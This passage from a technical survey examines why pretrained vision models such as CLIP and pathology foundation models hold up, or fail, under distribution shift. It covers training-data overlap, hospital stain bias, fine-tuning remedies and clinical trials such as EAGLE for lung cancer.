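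A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP's method does produce robust models. Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full captions. The two models had similar effective robustness, even though the classifier used almost none of the language in the captions.

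The other differences explained little of CLIP's robustness. Changing the prompts altered accuracy but did not make CLIP usefully more robust, and models trained on ImageNet with losses like CLIP's had little or no effective robustness. The experiments with random subsets had already shown that dataset size was an unlikely cause. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from which images it was trained on. Captions help indirectly by letting developers use varied images without labelling them.

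Part of CLIP's advantage may come from not having been trained on ImageNet. A model trained on ImageNet can learn quirks of that dataset that raise its ImageNet score but are less useful on the replica. Miller and colleagues found some evidence of this effect in CIFAR-10, where ImageNet models applied directly to the CIFAR-10 classes lost less accuracy on a replica than models trained on CIFAR-10 did. The YFCC models were not trained on ImageNet either, so Fang and colleagues' experiment cannot separate this effect from the benefit of more varied images.

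### Whether the test styles were already in the training data

Training on varied images might make a model more robust because it learns general features that work on styles it has never seen, or because the images include the test styles. For example, sketches are new to a model trained on ImageNet, but a dataset collected from the web contains many of them.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images often used to train CLIP. ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP classified 69% of sketches correctly when LAION contained a duplicate and 35% when the closest LAION image was quite different.

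They then removed the close matches and retrained CLIP. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION image that resembled it more than any ImageNet training image did. In total, they removed about 8.3 million of the 201 million images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Based on the trend for ImageNet-trained models, a model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so the close matches accounted for only a small part of CLIP's lead.

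This filter removed images similar to the test sketches but kept many other sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues followed up in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. After a similar filtering for six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. They then used the classifiers to build a training set of 57 million natural images and compared it with other sets of the same size. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in percent on test sets from which they had removed images in the wrong style.

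| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Most of CLIP's success on sketches and paintings comes from having trained on such pictures. When CLIP was trained without these renditions, its accuracy on them fell by more than half, while its accuracy on natural images did not fall. The models compared had the same network, training method and number of training images, so this is much stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of public models.

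The two experiments are compatible if other sketches can make up for the missing close matches. A model might learn what sketches look like from sketches of cats, learn about dogs from photographs, and then recognise a sketch of a dog. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tests this directly. CLIP trained only on natural images scored 19.5% on the tested sketches. Adding training images that included sketches of other classes raised the score to 36.9%, closing about 70% of the gap to 44.3%, which the paper treats as the achievable maximum.

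CLIP's features therefore seem to generalize fairly well within a style it has seen, but much less well across styles. Natural images still help somewhat. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. A developer who needs a model for sketches benefits from web-scale pretraining regardless of why it helps. But good results on sketches are weak evidence that the same model will work well on kinds of images that are rare on the web.

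### Images that pretraining did not cover well

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how well CLIP had learned each test image before any fine-tuning. Their measure, alignment, was the similarity between the image's features and those of a caption naming its correct class. They then fine-tuned the model on some domains of the DomainBed datasets, tested it on the others, and scored well-aligned and poorly aligned images separately. They excluded images with very low alignment, many of which were mislabeled, and images with very high alignment, which often contained the class name as text.

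| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that included the target domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood, the best single method, keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the model learned in pretraining and add few general features. Alignment also predicted accuracy better than similarity to the closest LAION image did, which suggests that having similar images in the training data is not enough if the model has not learned them well.

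CLIP classifies images using almost the same quantity as alignment, so alignment unsurprisingly predicts accuracy. Poorly aligned images are also harder to classify. They often show small objects in busy scenes, and even the model trained on the target domain was 15 points less accurate on them. But CLIPood's gap to that model grew from 6 points to 19, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. On poorly aligned wildlife photographs, CLIPood scored 19.9% and the model trained on the target domain scored 83.2%. The images contained the information needed to classify them, but CLIPood had not learned to use it from pretraining or from the other camera locations.

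Another way to test for general features is to use images that are unlikely to exist on the web. Older tests add blur, noise or compression, which are all common there. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, another shifts strips and colours as a digital glitch would, and a third covers the photograph with geometric shapes. They tested 58 vision models, two multimodal chatbots and 19 people on 16 broad classes, so guessing would score about 6%. The overall column averages all six distortions.

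| | Overall | Mosaic | Glitch | Geometric shapes | Brightness checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 81.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 54.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 34.3 | 53.1 |

The best model beat the best person overall, although people were still ahead on mosaics and glitches. This is the best evidence here that large-scale pretraining produces general features, since close copies of these images are unlikely to be in the training data. But the EVA models trained partly on images with hidden patches, so an object covered with shapes is not an entirely new problem for them. Li and colleagues also suspect that models use visible scraps of background when the object itself is hidden.

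Models pretrained on more web data did not always score higher. A medium-sized vision transformer pretrained on the full labelled ImageNet scored 47.1, while one pretrained on LAION captions scored 36.4. The LAION model also cuts images into larger patches, so this comparison cannot show whether the data caused the gap.

Li and colleagues raised one large model's average on the test from 57 to 88 by fine-tuning it on the distortions themselves, so there was room for improvement. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 50.2, both date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what the strongest vision models of 2026 can do.

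### Extrapolation and bias

Even very broad pretraining does not help with every shift. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, compared 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on sketches, but none had more than 1.8 points on ImageNetV2.

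They argue that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike anything in its fine-tuning data, but does not correct biases in those data. Logistic regression shows why. Suppose that all the fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace W, for instance because one measurement is always zero. Gradient descent can then change the weights only within W, and it ends at

w = w* + (the part of the starting weights perpendicular to W),

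where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. For inputs inside W, the model makes the same predictions whatever weights it started from. Pretraining matters only for inputs that reach outside W, much as in Kumar and colleagues' two-input example.

Deep networks do not have to behave this way, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea with four altered versions of ImageNet. In two of them, the test data contained nothing new. One added a colour tint that matched the class during training but not in the test, and the other changed how common the classes were. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to either. In the third version, the test images had tints that were absent from training, and in the fourth, they were upside down. Pretraining helped substantially with both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also divided ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R into images that could pass for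 ordinary ImageNet photographs and images that could not, and pretraining helped much more with the second group.

This seems to conflict with Jeon and colleagues' result that ImageNet pretraining greatly improved scores on controlled datasets, some of which contained misleading correlations. But they measured accuracy, while effective robustness subtracts whatever a model gains by doing better in-distribution. Some of their training sets also lacked attributes that appeared in the test set, and pretraining should help with those. Pretraining can still make a model trained on biased data more accurate, but it probably won't remove the bias.

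Pretraining can be combined with methods aimed at bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested models on satellite images from later years and measured accuracy in the worst region. To do well on this measure, a model must extrapolate to new years and avoid favouring the regions with the most training images. Pretraining corrected largely different mistakes from those corrected by retraining the last layer on balanced data, and using both methods corrected most of the mistakes that either corrected alone.

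Developers can also remove the bias from the fine-tuning data, which is easier when fine-tuning needs very little data. In the CelebA dataset, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, and fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset gave little effective robustness on the group with the lowest accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a set of 64 images by taking photographs of women and adding a copy of each with the opposite hair colour. CLIP fine-tuned on these images was accurate, and more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA, even though the 64 images included no men. Models trained from scratch needed many more edited images to reach similar accuracy, and generalized less well from women to men.

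## Evidence from hospitals, roads and other places of use

Much of the evidence from real-world use comes from pathology, where models face the kind of bias that pretraining does little to correct. Every laboratory slices, stains and scans tissue a little differently. Sample images in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) show that, in one collection of Dutch lymph-node slides, images from the Utrecht hospital are much more purple than those from the Radboud hospital. A model trained on slides from several hospitals can learn these differences along with the signs of disease.

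### How strongly features encode the hospital

Pathology foundation models are pretrained on thousands to millions of scanned slides. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested whether ten of them group images by biology or by hospital. They took 2,000 small patches of tissue from patients with five types of cancer at five medical centres, and found each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in feature space. Their robustness index, counted over all patches, is

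R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre.

Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A linear classifier on the features identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. This gap alone does not prove bias, because some patches may contain too little information to identify the cancer type. The errors are better evidence of bias. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 was wrong, the closest neighbours of the wrong class came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

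PathoROB, a larger benchmark from some of the same researchers, covers 20 models and 34 centres. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped build it, reports that all 20 models had robustness deficits. PathoROB's index counts only neighbours that match a patch in exactly one respect:

RI = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO is the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and OS the number with another class from the same centre. If 80 neighbours are of the first kind and 20 of the second, the index is 0.8. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and those pretrained on more data tended to score higher.

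### When the hospital decides the diagnosis

Features that encode which hospital a slide came from harm a classifier when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested this with the slides from Utrecht and Radboud. They trained linear classifiers on frozen features to separate tumour from normal tissue, and varied the share of tumour patches from each hospital. In the most extreme training set, every tumour patch came from Radboud and every normal patch from Utrecht. The test set was always the reverse.

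Accuracy was above 90% with balanced training data, but with the extreme set it fell below the 50% expected from guessing. This can happen when a classifier learns that purple tissue is healthy and then labels Utrecht's tumours as normal. Few real datasets are so unbalanced, but accuracy had already dropped significantly when 83% of the tumour patches came from one hospital.

Newer models such as UNI and Virchow held up somewhat better in the intermediate cases, even though Kömen and colleagues could generally identify the hospital more accurately from newer models' features. How accurately the hospital can be identified is therefore an imperfect guide to how much the hospital signal will harm a classifier, because the harm also depends on how easily the classifier can learn to recognize the disease instead.

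### Attempts to remove the signature

Stain normalisation, the usual remedy, recolours every image to match a reference, but Kömen and colleagues found that it only partly worked. For most models, a linear classifier still identified the hospital with over 80% accuracy when there were five sites and over 97% when there were two. Normalisation improved tumour detection with the extreme training set, but accuracy stayed below chance.

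Normalising stain colour can also remove useful information. Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, simulated five hospitals by recolouring one public set of mouth-tissue images, then tested networks pretrained on ImageNet on each simulated hospital in turn. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random cancer image above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training with random changes of stain colour gave an AUC of 0.894. Three standard normalisers gave 0.883, 0.865 and 0.827, although the simulated hospitals differed only in colour, which should have favoured normalisation. A classifier given only colour statistics reached 0.725, so colour carries some information about cancer as well as about the laboratory.

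Domain-adversarial training did no better than plain training in the same experiment. Its AUC was slightly lower and its average rank slightly better. The method aligned the four training hospitals with one another and used no images from the fifth, so the experiment does not test adaptation to a known hospital.

Retraining the foundation model has worked better. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features for lymph-node images clustered partly by hospital and not by whether tumour was present. Afterwards they clustered mostly by whether tumour was present, although none of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

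*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) objects that Filiot and colleagues had not disclosed their training objective or data, and offers an open method called SPECTRA. It uses a public set of tissue sections prepared with 13 stains and digitised on seven scanners. At each step, the model sees a patch under one combination of stain and scanner and has to find the same location among 900 patches from another combination. In simplified form, the loss for patch i is

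L = −ln [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)],

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between patch i and candidate j, and τ is 0.07. If the right candidate is 0.1 more similar than a rival, it counts for about four times as much. All the candidates share one stain and one scanner, so only the tissue can identify the match.

The two methods gave similar PathoROB scores.

| Model | Original | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
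|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA's scores may be slightly too high because its developers used PathoROB to choose when to stop training. More importantly, it is unclear how much a better index helps patients. On PathoROB's own classification tasks, SPECTRA changed average accuracy by half a point or less. The datasets for these tasks are balanced, so knowing the hospital does not help predict the class, and ignoring it improves accuracy little. Filiot and colleagues' models gained 1.7 points on average across 63 slide-level tasks such as grading tumours and predicting survival. Repeating Kömen and colleagues' experiment with the fine-tuned models would test more directly whether these models prevent misdiagnosis.

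### Accuracy at new hospitals

Concern about how models perform at new hospitals predates foundation models. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions and found that a network's performance at outside hospitals varied. Later work found that new data from the same institution can also be a new domain. A COVID-19 model tested by Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, had an AUC of 0.76 on its original patients and 0.67 on a second set, collected over a longer period.

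Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, measured how much pathology pretraining helps. They trained classifiers to distinguish 14 soft-tissue tumours and similar conditions on 835 slides from one London hospital, then tested the classifiers on new slides from that hospital and on 813 slides stained at 74 institutions. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the 14 diagnoses.

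| Model | Same hospital | 74 institutions |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93.2 | 86.9 |
| Virchow | 92.1 | 85.9 |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9 | 84.2 |
| PRISM | 88.2 | 81.1 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1 | 73.7 |
| Path Foundation | 91.1 | 73.6 |
| ResNet-50, no pathology pretraining | 82.1 | 46.6 |

The ResNet-50 lost 35.5 points, while the foundation models lost between 6 and 18. The networks differ in size and design, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference, but every foundation model did far better than the ResNet-50 on the outside slides.

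Adding 121 outside slides to the training set significantly improved UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5, Path Foundation and the ResNet-50 on the outside test. It made no clear difference to the other three, two of which had lost the least. The training set grew by only 14%, so variety probably mattered more than quantity. But the extra slides came from the same collection as the test slides, so this is evidence about adapting to a partly known target. Three models became slightly less accurate at the original hospital.

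### A trial in a working hospital

Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer*, ran their model on patients' slides as they arrived. The model, EAGLE, predicts from an ordinary stained slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the gene EGFR. The mutation determines which drugs a patient should get first. Hospitals often run a rapid genetic test for it, but the test uses up tissue needed for fuller sequencing.

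EAGLE was built by fine-tuning an open foundation model on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. Its AUC was 0.847 on other slides from that hospital and 0.870 on slides from elsewhere. The AUC was at least 0.86 on slides from Mount Sinai, also in New York, and on a large public collection, but 0.808 on slides from a hospital in Munich and 0.772 on slides from one in Gothenburg. The Munich and Gothenburg figures are uncertain because each hospital supplied fewer than 100 slides.

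EAGLE's AUC at Mount Sinai hardly depended on the scanner, but when the team digitised 224 of the hospital's slides on three scanners, its scores for the same slide correlated at only 0.83 to 0.94 between scanners. The proposed workflow uses fixed cut-offs to decide who skips the rapid test (patients with very low or very high scores) and who takes it (the rest). The same slide could therefore fall on different sides of a cut-off depending on the scanner.

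In the live trial, EAGLE reached an AUC of 0.890. The workflow could have avoided up to 43% of rapid tests while performing about as well as testing everyone. The trial was silent, meaning doctors did not act on the predictions, so it did not measure effects on treatment. It took place at the hospital that had supplied the training slides, so it is good evidence that the model works on new patients there. The evidence for other hospitals still comes from the retrospective tests.

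### Problems that better features cannot fix

Better features would probably make some failures less severe. Hua and Zhou's models had an AUC of about 0.95 on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on. On images of 150 patients from other institutions, a model with plain training scored 0.58, and one trained with their own method, designed to ignore stain differences, scored 0.50. They mainly blame magnification, since the new images showed tissue at about twice the apparent size. Changing the magnification within the original dataset had already lowered the AUC of all ten methods they tested to between 0.55 and 0.66. Pretraining on slides at many magnifications might help.

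But normal tissue was also defined differently in the new dataset, and a model cannot learn a new definition from better features. Another 328 images showed a precancerous condition that was not in the training data. The models gave these images an average cancer probability of anywhere from 0.35 to 0.99, depending on the training run. Someone has to decide how the model should handle such patients, and label some examples.

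Stricter labels can also show that a task is harder than it looked. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* describes networks that sorted children's X-rays into normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. When the researchers repeated the experiment at a hospital that also used pathogen tests to make the diagnosis, one network's average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell by 0.19, and its score for viral pneumonia fell by 0.32. The patients and images changed too, so the labels may not explain the whole drop.

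In other cases the image lacks the necessary information. EAGLE scored 0.90 on samples from the original lung tumour but 0.75 on samples from metastases, which contained less tissue on average. Campanella and colleagues therefore limited the live trial to samples from original tumours.

Screening for diabetic eye disease in Thailand shows how a validation study can miss problems that arise in clinics. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested a model on 25,326 gradable retinal photographs from the national screening programme, but clinics also have to deal with photographs too poor to grade. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics and found that conditions there affected both the model's performance and the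 nurses' work.

The model could still perform well in practice. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) later followed patients through the national programme. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and retina specialists detected 84.8%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Fixing poor photographs and awkward workflows requires better cameras, training and procedures, whatever features the model uses.

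### Roads, satellites and missing comparisons

The driving and satellite results in earlier sections are based on data from real places, but researchers scored the models afterwards on stored images. These results show that such shifts occur and that remedies can work less well than hoped, as adaptation did in Kalluri and colleagues' test of place recognition in Asia. A benchmark score does not measure the consequences of an error, such as a crash or a wrongly mapped village, or how often a driver or analyst would have caught the error.

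Field reports can measure those costs, but they rarely show what would have happened without pretraining or adaptation. Campanella and colleagues compared EAGLE's workflow with the existing genetic test. That comparison is the right one for a hospital deciding whether to use EAGLE, but it does not show how much of EAGLE's accuracy came from the foundation model. A silent trial could measure this with little extra effort by running a second model, trained without the foundation model, on the same incoming slides.

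Published reports are also a selected sample. A team seeking approval for a product has much more reason to publish a successful trial than a hospital has to write a paper about a disappointing tool it stopped using. Campanella and colleagues, for example, plan to use their trial to seek approval. Hua and Zhou published a clear failure, but they added the test on outside patients only after both of the journal's reviewers pointed out that simulated hospitals could not show that a model transfers to real ones.
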